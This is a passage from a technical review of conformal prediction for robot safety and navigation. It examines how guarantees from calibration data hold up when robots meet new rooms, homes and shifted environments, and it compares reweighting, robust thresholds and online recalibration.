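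The 15% error rate applies to the room as a whole. In at least 85% of rooms, the boxes from all positions enclose the obstacles, so any overlap of those boxes encloses them too. Using the worst-case score makes the boxes large at first, but it lets the robot shrink them to their overlap without exceeding the 15% error rate. If each view had its own 15% chance of missing part of an obstacle, ten independent views would give an 80% chance of at least one miss, and a single miss is enough to delete part of a real chair from the map.

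The planner moves the robot only through space it has marked as free, and it rejects any state from which the robot could no longer avoid a collision. If the free space contains no obstacle, the robot cannot hit one. The collision rate over new rooms is therefore at most the misdetection rate, which calibration has limited to 15%. The argument requires that the obstacles stay still and that the robot knows its own position. It also covers only obstacles the camera can see, because the score excludes hidden ones. The planner must avoid those by staying out of space it has not yet seen.

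The 85% is a share of rooms. In a covered room, the robot is safe on every route as long as the furniture stays where it is. In an uncovered room, the robot misses part of an obstacle from at least one position, and it will probably miss it again whenever it returns there. Moving the sofa creates a new environment in the paper's sense, but it is hardly an independent draw, since the rest of the room is unchanged.

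### Chairs in one room

Each calibration room contained one to five randomly placed chairs from 3D-Front, a collection of furniture models by professional designers. In 100 further simulated rooms of the same kind, the robot had no collisions and no misdetections, although the guarantee allowed either in 15% of rooms. The worst-case score is evidently cautious, partly because it covers positions the robot never visits. This caution meant the robot reached its goal slightly less often than it did with the baselines.

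With 200 rooms for training the detector and 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of test rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%. A smaller calibration set needs a stricter threshold to keep the same 99% confidence, and this outweighed the benefit of the better detector.

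Dixit and colleagues tested the margin from simulation on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They ran both methods in 30 layouts of four to eight chairs. With the worst-case margin, the robot was safe in 27 of the 30 trials (90%). With the baseline, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. A 90% rate over 30 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 97%, so the test can't closely confirm the 85% figure, but the difference between the two methods is too large to be luck.

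The layouts and the real camera were new to the system, and none of the eight chair models had appeared in training or calibration. Some layouts also had more chairs than any calibration room. A room's score depends on its worst-detected chair, so crowded rooms should have higher scores, and the method still worked despite this unfavourable shift. The test is good evidence about unfamiliar chairs, but all 30 layouts were in the same room, so it covers only one unfamiliar room, and it included no other obstacles, such as glass tables or trailing cables.

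### Searching a house for an answer

*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) applies the population view to whole houses. An owner gives a robot a question, such as "Where did I leave the black suitcase?", and four possible answers, and the robot explores a home it has never seen until it can answer. Each scenario consists of a scanned building, a time limit, a starting position, a question and its true answer. The guarantee assumes that scenarios are independent draws from one distribution.

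At each stop, the robot takes a picture. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, gives each answer y a confidence f(y) and gives the picture a relevance between 0 and 1. The robot needs the relevance because the model often gives confident answers while the camera is facing an empty wall. The method combines the two numbers into a penalty for each answer:

penalty(y) = relevance × (1 − f(y)).

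The penalty is high only when the picture is relevant and the model gives the answer little confidence. Apart from an added constant, the nonconformity score of a whole search is the largest penalty the true answer receives at any step, much as KnowNo scores a job by its lowest confidence. After calibration, the robot drops an answer as soon as its penalty exceeds the threshold, and it stops when one answer is left. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.50, a search for the suitcase might go like this:

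| View | Relevance | Penalty: bedroom | Living room | Storage room | Dining room | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | all four |
| Living room, no suitcase | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.48 | bedroom, storage room, dining room |
| Storage room, suitcase on a shelf | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.86 | storage room |

At the blank wall, the model scores the bedroom far above the other answers, but the low relevance keeps the robot from ruling anything out. The answers that remain after all the steps are exactly those whose largest penalty is within the threshold. They therefore include the true answer at the guaranteed rate, and the robot can check the set after every picture without raising the error rate.

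This method handles closed-loop shift differently from the worst-case margin. It uses the same exploration procedure in calibration and in use, and the threshold affects only when the robot stops. If a developer improves the way the robot explores, the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold.

If time runs out with several answers left, or if the robot has ruled out all four, it gives the answer the model ranked highest for the most relevant picture, and the guarantee does not cover that guess. With the vision-language model in the main experiments, even searching up to the time limit produced the right answer in only 58% of cases, so a robot with a 90% target would often have to guess. GPT-4V, a stronger model at the time, raised the figure to 74%.

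### Which houses were on which side

The questions are based on HM3D, a collection of three-dimensional scans of real buildings. GPT-4V drafted questions from random views of each scan, and the researchers removed those that were too easy or about objects that weren't there. They then randomly split the remaining 500 questions, which covered 267 buildings, into 300 for calibration and 200 for testing.

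The split is by question, and the paper describes no step to keep all of a building's questions in the same set. There are about two questions per building. If no building has more than two, about 56% of the test questions in a random split concern a building that also appears in the calibration set.

This overlap probably does little harm to the threshold, which is a single number and can't store the layout of a particular house. The vision-language model also learned nothing from the calibration houses. But a random split by question makes new questions exchangeable with old ones, including questions about the same buildings, so it doesn't show what happens when every test building is new. The overlap could matter more in a side experiment in which Ren and colleagues trained the model on 300 of the questions and tested it on the other 200. Success rose from 56% to 68%, and if that split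 was also by question, part of the gain may come from what the model learned about the test houses during training.

The main results also measure speed more than coverage. The calibrated robot used 71% of its allowed steps to reach 58% success, while a robot that stopped when the relevance passed a fixed value used 85%. In the physical test, a wheeled robot answered two questions in each of three home- or office-like settings and got four of the six right, against a target of 50%. The settings were new, but six questions are too few to check a coverage rate.

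### Newer methods that calibrate by environment

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the worst-case score from boxes to labels in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*. Their robot divides the ground into cells and has to label each one, because it must stay 4 m from a person but only 0.5 m from a tree. An environment's score is the largest error in any cell, at any time, along any path. Since nobody can test every path, they approximate the maximum with ten paths per environment, which makes the guarantee approximate too.

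Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 50 simulated outdoor environments, with a 90% target, and tested on 61 more. In 55 of the 61, the label sets contained the true label everywhere the robot had measured. Those environments all had nine trees in fixed rows under a midday sun. The researchers then generated environments with between one and ten trees, placed at random, at dawn or dusk. The objects were still of the same kinds, but the sets were right in only 49 of 61 environments, or 80%. A drop of six environments could be partly chance. They observed that the changes to the trees affected the results more than the light did. If moving familiar trees can lower coverage by ten points, a population of homes has to match the customers' homes in details such as how much furniture there is and where people put it.

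The change reduced mission success less than it reduced the maps' coverage. The robot reached its goal while keeping safe distances in 97% of environments before the change and 93% after it. A wrong label often does no harm if the robot's path doesn't go near it, so the success rate can stay above the target even after coverage has fallen below it.

Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, also get a guarantee over environments, but without conformal prediction. A perception contract bounds how far a robot's perception can be from the truth, and the inverse form turns each estimate into a region that should contain the real obstacle. The paper trains a network to draw several ellipses that together cover the obstacles. It treats a whole trial, with random obstacle positions and a random start and goal, as one independent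 draw, so steps within a trial can depend on each other, as in the conformal methods that score whole episodes.

Their theorem states that, with high confidence, the average error on new trials is at most the average error on the training trials plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trials. This is weaker than a conformal guarantee because the extra term contains an unspecified constant and grows with the complexity of the network, so the theorem gives no definite error rate for the trained network. It is also weaker because it bounds an average over steps and obstacle points, so the error could be large at one chair leg in every trial while the average stays low. Closed-loop shift is also a problem, because the theorem assumes trials under a fixed controller, and a planner that uses the new ellipses to steer may take different routes.

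In simulation, the ellipses covered more than 99% of obstacle points on average. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 88% of 50 trials with a sofa and a chair, and in 90% of 50 trials with two sofas. Simpler versions with one or two ellipses succeeded in 70% to 86% of trials. The positions changed from trial to trial, but the arena stayed the same size and the obstacles were always chairs and sofas.

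*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these methods, comes closest to a household task. A robot has to find an object such as a bed or a toilet in a home it has no map of, and a vision-language model scores each possible move. In calibration, the researchers look for the path to the object that keeps the lowest move score as high as possible, and that lowest score determines the score of the whole search. In use, the robot ignores moves that score below the calibrated cutoff and backtracks when it has no moves left to try. If the search has enough time and the robot carries out its moves reliably, it finds the object at least as often as the cutoff leaves a path to it.

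The calibration used 500 searches in scanned homes, with a target success rate of 70% in simulation and 55% for the physical robot. The robot found the object in 86% of searches in one collection of scans, 77% in another, and 83% of 24 trials in two real one-bedroom apartments. These rates are above the targets, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee because the targets were low. Without calibration, the robot succeeded in 81%, 69% and 67% of cases, respectively. Calibration did make the searches more successful, but that benefit is separate from the guarantee.

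Chen and colleagues consider the two apartments in-distribution because they are standard apartments like those in the scans. But the theorem requires the apartments to be sampled from the same distribution as the scanned homes, which resemblance doesn't establish. The researchers acknowledge that the physical guarantee depends on real apartments being exchangeable with simulated ones. The robot used in calibration must also match the one deployed. In simulation, lowering the camera from 0.9 m to 0.45 m cut the success rate from 86% to 67%, and the researchers calibrated separately with a simulated camera matching the physical robot's.

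A developer can also narrow the population to places that look alike. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) does this for errors in predicting how a robot will move, for example on an icy stretch of road. Its guarantee for a new place needs calibration data only from other places that look similar. To use the method in a home, the developer would have to assume that floors that look alike are about equally slippery.

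### What was new in each test

The experiments differ a good deal in what the robot had not met before:

| Test | What was new | What stayed the same or overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues, simulated | chair layouts | room size, furniture collection |
| Dixit and colleagues, physical | chair layouts, chair models, real camera | one room, only chairs |
| Ren and colleagues, simulated | questions | probably many of the houses |
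| Ren and colleagues, physical | three settings | two questions in each setting |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues, simulated | positions of people and vehicles; later also trees and light | size of the site, kinds of object |
| Du and colleagues, simulated | positions of furniture, start and goal | arena, kinds of furniture |
| Chen and colleagues, physical | two apartments | target objects from the simulated searches |

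None of these tests calibrates on some of a large sample of homes and measures coverage in the rest. Feliren and colleagues tested in buildings they had not used for calibration, and coverage of whole routes usually fell short. But they had calibrated in the buildings where the agents were trained, so a defender of the population view can fairly reply that the test buildings were not drawn from the same population. A fair test would keep both the calibration and test buildings out of training.

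Such a test is feasible with existing data. *SCORE* (2026), a method for flying in enclosed spaces, already calibrates on held-out scenes that share no map with the others. The 267 buildings used in *Explore until Confident* could be split the same way, with about 160 for calibration and the rest for testing. How precisely that would estimate coverage in a new home depends on how much scores vary between homes compared with within one.

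## The view that shift can be corrected or bounded in advance

The population view requires calibration homes that resemble the customers' homes, and a developer may know that they don't. For example, the calibration kitchens may have been mostly tidy, while the customers' are mostly cluttered. People who think shift can be corrected or bounded in advance accept that this mismatch is a distribution shift, but they argue that the developer can account for it before deployment by using larger prediction sets. If the developer knows how the mix of situations differs, reweighting the calibration cases restores the promised coverage. If the developer knows only how large the difference could be, a stricter threshold protects against every shift up to that size.

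### Reweighting the calibration cases

Suppose 20% of the calibration tasks took place in cluttered kitchens and the rest in tidy ones, but 60% of the robot's tasks in use take place in cluttered kitchens. The threshold covers 95% of tasks in tidy kitchens and 70% in cluttered ones. Coverage in calibration is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised. In use it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration case a weight, the likelihood ratio:

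w(x) = probability of situation x in use ÷ probability of x in calibration.

If 60% of kitchens in use are cluttered but only 20% were in calibration, a cluttered calibration kitchen gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a tidy one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The method assumes covariate shift, so the right answer in a given situation must be the same in use as in calibration.

To see why these weights are right, suppose someone mixes up the records of one calibration kitchen and one new kitchen, one cluttered and the other tidy. The chance of drawing a tidy calibration kitchen and a cluttered new one is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The odds that the cluttered kitchen is the new one are therefore six to one, which is the ratio of the two kitchens' weights, 3 to 0.5. In the ordinary rank argument, each of the N+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. With covariate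 shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The threshold is now a weighted quantile. The developer divides each case's weight by the total, including the new case's weight, to get that case's share. The new case's score is unknown, so the developer treats it as infinite. The developer then adds up the shares, starting from the lowest score, and the threshold is the first calibration score at which the sum reaches 1−ε.

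Suppose 80 of 400 calibration cases are cluttered and have a weight of 3 each, while the other 320 have a weight of 0.5. The calibration weights then add up to 400. If the new kitchen is cluttered, its own weight brings the total to 403, and 90% of that is 362.7, so at most 37.3 units of calibration weight can lie above the threshold. The unweighted threshold would be the 361st smallest score, with 39 cases above it. If the highest scores all came from cluttered kitchens, only 12 cases would lie above the weighted threshold. The robot would therefore keep more options and ask more questions, and its coverage over the new mix would return to at least 90%.

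The 90% is still an average over the mix, so an owner whose kitchen is always cluttered might get less.

Reweighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the quantile. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of cases as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 400²/800 = 200, so the shift halves the effective size of the calibration set.

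### When the threshold becomes infinite

If the new case's share of the total weight is greater than ε, the calibration cases' shares add up to less than 1−ε, so the threshold is infinite and the robot keeps every option. This is also why eight unweighted cases are too few for a 90% target, since the new case's share is 1/9, or 11%. Weights can raise the number of cases needed. With 25 calibration cases, five of them cluttered, a new cluttered kitchen has a share of 3/28, or 10.7%, and the robot has to ask. With 30 cases, six of them cluttered, the share is 3/33, or 9.1%, and the threshold is the highest calibration score.

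The problem is worst for situations that are rare in calibration but common in use. If cluttered kitchens made up 1% of the calibration tasks, each would get a weight of 60, and the developer would need about 540 cases to get a finite threshold for a cluttered kitchen.

If the calibration set came from a source with no cluttered kitchens, the ratio would be 0.6 divided by zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring absolute continuity, which means that anything that can happen in use must have had some chance of happening in calibration. Weighting data from tidy kitchens cannot make it represent cluttered kitchens that the calibration process could never have produced.

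### Where the weights come from

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using five features, including frequency and angle. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some values became more common, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
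| Unweighted | no shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true ratio known | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, ratio estimated | shifted | 91.0% |

The last row matters most for a robot, because nobody would know the true ratio. The researchers estimated it from unlabelled data (measurements from the shifted set without the noise levels) by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from shifted ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being from the shifted set, the case's weight is p/(1−p). Any constant factor in the weights cancels when the developer divides each weight by the total.

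Logistic regression and random forests gave the same average coverage. The conditions were favourable, though, with only five features and a shift that had exactly the mathematical form logistic regression assumes. Even so, in about 2% of cases the random forests estimated the probability p that a case came from the shifted set as 1, which gives an infinite weight. The researchers dealt with this by limiting p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

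A household robot works from images with many thousands of pixels, where a ratio of probabilities is much harder to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this when a simple quantity causes the shift. If the share of cluttered kitchens changes but cluttered kitchens look the same in use as in calibration, the ratio for whole images reduces to the ratio for clutter, 3 or 0.5. In their similar example, one hospital keeps each patient's sensitive trait private but shares the patients' other data with a second hospital, along with the proportion who have the trait. If patients with the same trait are alike in both hospitals, that proportion is enough to compute the weights. A developer could similarly ask customers a few questions about their kitchens instead of collecting pictures, but the correction would cover only what the developer asked about.

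### How much coverage an uncorrected shift can cost

Even when a developer cannot compute the ratio, the total variation distance limits how far coverage could fall. This follows almost by definition, since the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Once the developer has calibrated, the threshold is a fixed number, and "the new score is at or below the threshold" is an event. If the total variation distance between calibration cases and new cases is d, the probability of that event can differ between the two by at most d. Averaging over calibration sets gives

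coverage in the new house ≥ 1 − ε − d.

With a target of 0.85 and a shift of 0.20, the floor is 0.65. If the developer used a calibration-conditional guarantee, the floor holds with the same confidence, 1−δ.

The floor describes the worst case, in which the whole shift moves probability from tasks the robot would have covered to tasks it would miss. Most shifts reduce coverage by less. In the clutter example, the distance between the two mixes is 0.4, so the floor for a 90% target is 50%, but actual coverage was 80%. The bound is tighter when the developer measures only the distance between the score distributions. For example, a change of wallpaper can make two sets of images completely different without changing the scores.

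Barber and colleagues, whose electricity example showed coverage falling as data drift, prove a more general bound. They let the developer choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, according to how far the case can be trusted, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢ dᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two cases' own distributions. With equal weights and a shift of 0.20, this comes to almost 0.36, and the floor for an 85% target drops to about 0.49. The direct bound's 0.65 is better here, but it needs independent calibration cases from one distribution. The bound by Barber and colleagues also allows dependent cases and mixed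 sources.

Fixed weights help when the data come from mixed sources. Suppose a developer has 400 tasks from flats and 400 from farmhouses, and the customer lives in a flat. The new home is at a distance of 0.05 from the flats and 0.40 from the farmhouses. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is about 37 percentage points. If the developer reduces the farmhouses' weight to 0.1, the bound is about 15 points. Reducing all the weights to zero would make the bound zero, but the threshold would then be infinite.

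Likelihood-ratio weights restore full coverage if they are accurate, but the guarantee lapses if they are wrong, even when there was no shift to correct. Fixed weights keep the full guarantee when the cases are exchangeable and lose some coverage when they aren't. Barber and colleagues think a rough idea of which cases are most relevant is usually enough to choose the weights. But calculating the coverage floor requires numerical estimates of the distances, and the example above used invented ones.

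*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the same bound from coverage to the average of any loss that shrinks as the prediction set grows. Its lemma implies that a shift of d can raise the average loss by at most d times the range of the loss. Suppose bringing the wrong soda is a loss of 1 and putting a metal bowl in the microwave is a loss of 10. A shift of 0.20 could then add up to 2 to the average loss per task, if the whole shift went towards microwave errors. Coverage would fall by at most 20 points whichever error the shift produced, so a lower bound on coverage does not measure how serious the errors are.

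### Preparing for every shift of a given size

The direct bound limits how far coverage can fall, so a developer can raise the threshold in advance to compensate. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a method called robust conformal prediction. The developer chooses a radius r, which defines a ball containing every distribution within that distance of the calibration distribution. The threshold must give coverage of 1−ε for the worst distribution in the ball.

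Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, so finding it doesn't require a search through infinitely many distributions. The quantile is taken at a higher level, which depends only on the target coverage, the radius and the kind of distance. They work with f-divergences, which average some function f of the likelihood ratio. Total variation is an f-divergence, but their theorems exclude it. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, give the formula for total variation. The level is 1 − ε + r, where 1 − ε is the target coverage and r is the radius.

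With a target of 0.85 and 400 calibration cases, the thresholds are as follows:

| Radius r | Quantile level | Threshold (rank among 400 scores) | Fewest cases that give a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 341st | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 361st | 9 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 381st | 19 |
| 0.14 | 0.99 | 397th | 99 |
| 0.15 or more | 1 | infinite | no number is enough |

Once the radius reaches ε, the robot has to keep every option. For KnowNo, this means keeping all five options and asking for help at every step. At an 85% target, a shift of 0.15 could mean that 15% of the new tasks have scores higher than any threshold the developer might choose, and more calibration data doesn't help. The shift of 0.20 in the earlier example is therefore too large to correct for at that target. The developer could instead calibrate at the 90% level and promise 70%.

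Below that limit, the total variation ball has an advantage over likelihood ratios because it includes distributions with cases that never occurred in calibration. Suppose objects like the unopened insulin pen make up 5% of a household's tasks and nothing else changes. The distance is then 0.05, and calibrating at the 90% level keeps overall coverage above 85%. The robot might still get every one of those objects wrong, since the right place may not be among its options. Overall coverage holds because calibrating at 90% instead of 85% covers more of the familiar tasks.

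Other divergences give finite thresholds for larger shifts, but they exclude things that could not have appeared in calibration. The chi-square divergence is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. For the change from 20% to 60% cluttered kitchens, it is ½ × (0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.5²) = 0.5. A developer who wants 90% coverage for every shift of that size has to calibrate at about the 99.2% level, which sets the threshold at the 398th smallest of 400 calibration scores. The same shift has a size of 0.4 in total variation, and guaranteeing 90% coverage for every shift of that size would require the robot to ask about everything. Anything with no chance of appearing in calibration makes the chi-square divergence infinite, so no finite radius covers it.

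A developer who does not know the direction of a shift must set a higher threshold than one who can reweight. If cluttered kitchens have the higher scores, and the developer knows how much more cluttered the new kitchens are, reweighting leaves between 12 and 39 scores above the threshold for a new cluttered kitchen. The threshold can have only two scores above it when all the developer knows is that the chi-square divergence is 0.5.

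If the true shift is larger than the radius, coverage falls below the target gradually. With the 398th score as the threshold and a true chi-square divergence of 1.0, twice what the developer planned for, coverage would still be at least 87%. The radius therefore only needs to be approximately right.

### How developers might choose the radius

Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from the calibration data. They reason that future cases could plausibly differ from the average by as much as some groups of calibration cases already do. A developer could sort the calibration tasks by brightness, clutter or some other feature, and find the slice with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least, say, 10% of the tasks. The developer then raises the threshold until that slice also has 90% coverage, and works out which radius would have given the same threshold.

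Since checking every possible slice takes too much computation when there are many features, the paper proposes two shortcuts. One samples directions at random and requires good coverage along most of them. The other fits a regression that predicts the score from the features, and protects against a shift in the direction where the score rises fastest. The paper describes the approach as well motivated but still heuristic. It prepares the robot for a house that is like the hardest tenth of the calibration tasks, but not for one that is harder in a way that none of those tasks were.

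Their reason for expecting a shift also challenges the population view. They cite a study by Recht and co-workers, who built new test sets for two well-known image collections by following the original procedures. The accuracy of published models fell by 3% to 15% on one collection and by more than 11% on the other. If careful researchers can't redraw a sample of labelled photographs from the same distribution, a robot maker will probably struggle to do so with homes.

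### What a one-centimetre shift costs a robot arm

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a monitor that predicts whether a robot will break a rule later in its current movement. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. In their main test, a simulated arm picks up a 3 cm box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down elsewhere. One rule limits the box's speed near the inspector.

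During calibration, the box started at a random point in a square 20 cm wide. In use, the researchers moved the square 1 cm along each axis, which put about 10% of the probability on starting points that were impossible before. The scores, which measure how far the monitor's predictions are from what happens, shifted less, by an estimated 0.051 in total variation. With an 80% target, the robust threshold is therefore at about the 85% level. Allowing for the 1 cm move used a quarter of the 20% allowed error rate, though a different score might have been less sensitive.

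The paper's other example is the altitude of a simulated F-16. The researchers raised the standard deviation of the random noise in its altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet, a shift of 0.142. In 50 repetitions of the test, each with 2,000 calibration flights, only the robust threshold reached the 80% target. The ordinary threshold also reached it when they used more cautious scores that bound each part of a rule separately. A cautious score alone can be enough to handle a modest shift, much as Dixit and colleagues' worst-case margin was enough to handle more crowded rooms.

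Both examples support the theorem, but the radius was estimated using data from the new distribution. For the arm, Zhao and colleagues compared 800 movements from calibration with 800 from the shifted setting, all with known outcomes. They did this to check the method, and say that in practice the radius can be treated as a tuning parameter. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same approach to rules about space as well as time.

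Some engineers leave the radius out. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes a safety filter for a simulated F-16's throttle and treats the larger threshold as optional. Under the hardest combination of noise, delays and changed aerodynamics, the aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs with the filter and in 12 of 20 without it. Without a stated radius, this result is evidence only about those runs and carries no guarantee for other conditions.

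### Generating calibration data for the new environment

A ball around one fixed calibration distribution has to be large to cover environments that vary a lot. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the radius by moving the centre. The method generates synthetic calibration data to match the robot's current environment, so the robust threshold has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and reality.

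The method assumes that the robot can observe a nuisance parameter, a quantity such as traffic density or visibility that captures how environments differ. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, learns from several environments how the robot's prediction errors depend on this parameter. In a new environment, the robot measures the parameter, generates a set of errors for that value, and computes a threshold from them. Generating the errors directly takes much less computation than generating whole trajectories. A household version might estimate clutter from the doorway and generate errors for kitchens with that much clutter.

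The correction uses the Wasserstein distance instead of total variation. This distance measures how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into another. In the version used here, no score moves by more than the radius, so the developer adds the radius to the threshold. If clutter lowers a language model's confidence in the right option by up to 0.05 in every task, and KnowNo's confidence cutoff was 0.21, lowering it to 0.16 is enough. The total variation distance for the same shift could be close to 1 if the scores were tightly bunched, because it counts a small move the same as a large one.

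The researchers tested the method in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid each other. A simulated vehicle had to reach its goal along a two-lane corridor shared with two other vehicles, one of which came towards it in its own lane. They created ten environments by slightly raising the range of the other vehicles' speeds and moving their destinations sideways in steps. They trained the diffusion model on five environments and kept the other five for testing. The nuisance parameter was the other vehicles' average sideways speed during a short observation period. The target was 90%.

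| Calibration | Result across the ten environments |
|---|---|
| Real data from one fixed environment | frequent collisions when the vehicle planned once and did not correct its route |
| Synthetic data for the observed environment, no robust correction | some collisions under the same conditions |
| Synthetic data with robust correction, radius estimated from test data | 90% coverage target met, almost no collisions |
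| Synthetic data with robust correction, radius from a theoretical bound | 90% coverage target met, almost no collisions |

Synthetic data alone was not enough, even in a simple simulator. The generated errors were closest to the real ones when the parameter matched the environment, but some difference remained, and the robust correction had to account for it. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, including in cases where coverage had fallen below the target, so the collision figures are weaker evidence about the method than the coverage figures. Planning took less than half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, which is fast enough for a slow household robot.

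The test environments were new in a narrow sense, because they varied along a single dimension and four of the five unseen ones lay between two that the diffusion model had trained on. The guarantee also requires that the planner can always find a route that satisfies its constraints. Rahaman and colleagues leave for later work the cases in which other agents react to the robot or the environment keeps changing, both of which are normal in a home with children or a dog.

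### Who supplies the numbers for a new house

Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They offer two ways to estimate it if some data from the new environment is available. One compares test scores with generated scores directly, and the other puts the diffusion model's error on a small validation set into a theoretical bound. If there is no data from the new environment, they use data from the most similar environments already seen. That is reasonable in a corridor with one varying parameter, but in a house someone must decide which differences matter before seeing the inside.

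Unlabelled pictures would be the easiest data to get. An owner could send photographs before delivery, or the robot could look around before starting work. The classifier method needs only unlabelled data, but a classifier can very easily tell pictures of one kitchen from a calibration set of other kitchens, because the same fridge and tiles appear in every picture. Its predicted probabilities would be close to 0 or 1, the estimated weights would be enormous, and the robot would ask about everything. Limiting the weights, as Tibshirani and colleagues did for the random forests, would prevent that, but when most weights are at the limit, they no longer estimate the ratio that the theorem requires.

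Total variation has the same problem. If a classifier can tell new pictures from old ones with 95% accuracy on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between the two sets of pictures is at least 0.90. A floor of 0.85 − 0.90 is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The distance between the scores is probably much smaller, but it can't be estimated from unlabelled pictures because calculating a score requires the right answer. Pictures also can't show a change in what owners mean by "put the leftovers away", which would break the assumption behind the weights.

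A developer could estimate the radius from labelled cases in the house, but having enough of them would make the radius largely unnecessary. With 800 labelled tasks from the new home, matching the number of movements Zhao and colleagues used, the developer could calibrate on those tasks directly and get the ordinary guarantee with no correction for shift. With only a few dozen, the estimate of the radius would be uncertain, and the theorems assume the radius is known.

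The remaining way to set the radius is to use data from other homes. A developer could measure how far the scores in each calibration home are from the scores in the rest, and choose a radius that covers 95% of these distances. But this is evidence about the next house only if that house differs from the calibration homes about as much as they differ from each other, which the population view also assumes.

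Correcting for shift in advance is most convincing when the developer causes the change or can measure it. If a company starts selling to people in small flats, it knows roughly how the mix of kitchens will change, and its old calibration set probably includes some small kitchens that it can reweight. It can also allow for a few percent of tasks going wrong in ways it can't specify, as long as that share stays well below ε. The company can't use either method to find out how much a particular customer's kitchen differs from the kitchens it has data on.

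## The view that the robot should recalibrate inside the home

A robot gathers data about its owner's kitchen every day it works there. Supporters of this view therefore want the robot to start with the factory threshold and adjust that threshold as it learns whether its prediction sets contained the right answer.

The argument is most persuasive for differences specific to the household. If a family wants its leftovers in the compost bin, the misses would show up within a few evenings, and a looser threshold could bring the compost bin back into the prediction set. The robot also doesn't need to estimate the size or direction of the shift.

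### Adjusting the error level after every task

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the rule that much later work builds on. The robot keeps its calibration scores, but it replaces the fixed error level ε with a working level ε(t), which it changes after each task t:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + γ(ε − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 0 if the prediction set contained the right answer and 1 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. Even if the calibration scores don't match the new home, a different error level will often give the promised coverage there, and the rule searches for that level by trial and error.

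With a target ε of 0.15 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0425 and a covered task raises it by 0.0075. Three misses and seventeen covered tasks cancel out, which is a miss rate of 15%. Suppose the robot has 400 calibration scores and gets its first four tasks in the new home wrong:

| Misses so far | ε(t) | Threshold (rank among 400 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 341st |
| 1 | 0.1075 | 358th |
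| 2 | 0.065 | 375th |
| 3 | 0.0225 | 392nd |
| 4 | −0.02 | infinite |

After the fourth miss, the robot keeps every option and asks about every task. Each of those tasks counts as covered, so after three of them the level rises back above zero, and the robot resumes with its highest calibration score as the threshold.

### The bound on the long-run error rate

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates, and no probability enters the proof. Over T tasks the working level changes by γ times the difference between the misses the target allows and the misses that happened. Rearranged, this is

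misses − εT = (ε(1) − ε(T+1)) ÷ γ.

The right-hand side can't grow with T, because the working level can't go far. Once it drops below zero the set contains every option, so the next task can't be a miss and the level has to rise. Once it goes above one the set is empty, so the next task must be a miss and the level has to fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Starting from 0.15, the long-run miss rate differs from the target by at most

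(0.85 + 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × T) = 18/T,

which is 0.18 after 100 tasks and 0.018 after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that the robot's own actions have changed, so closed-loop shift doesn't affect it.

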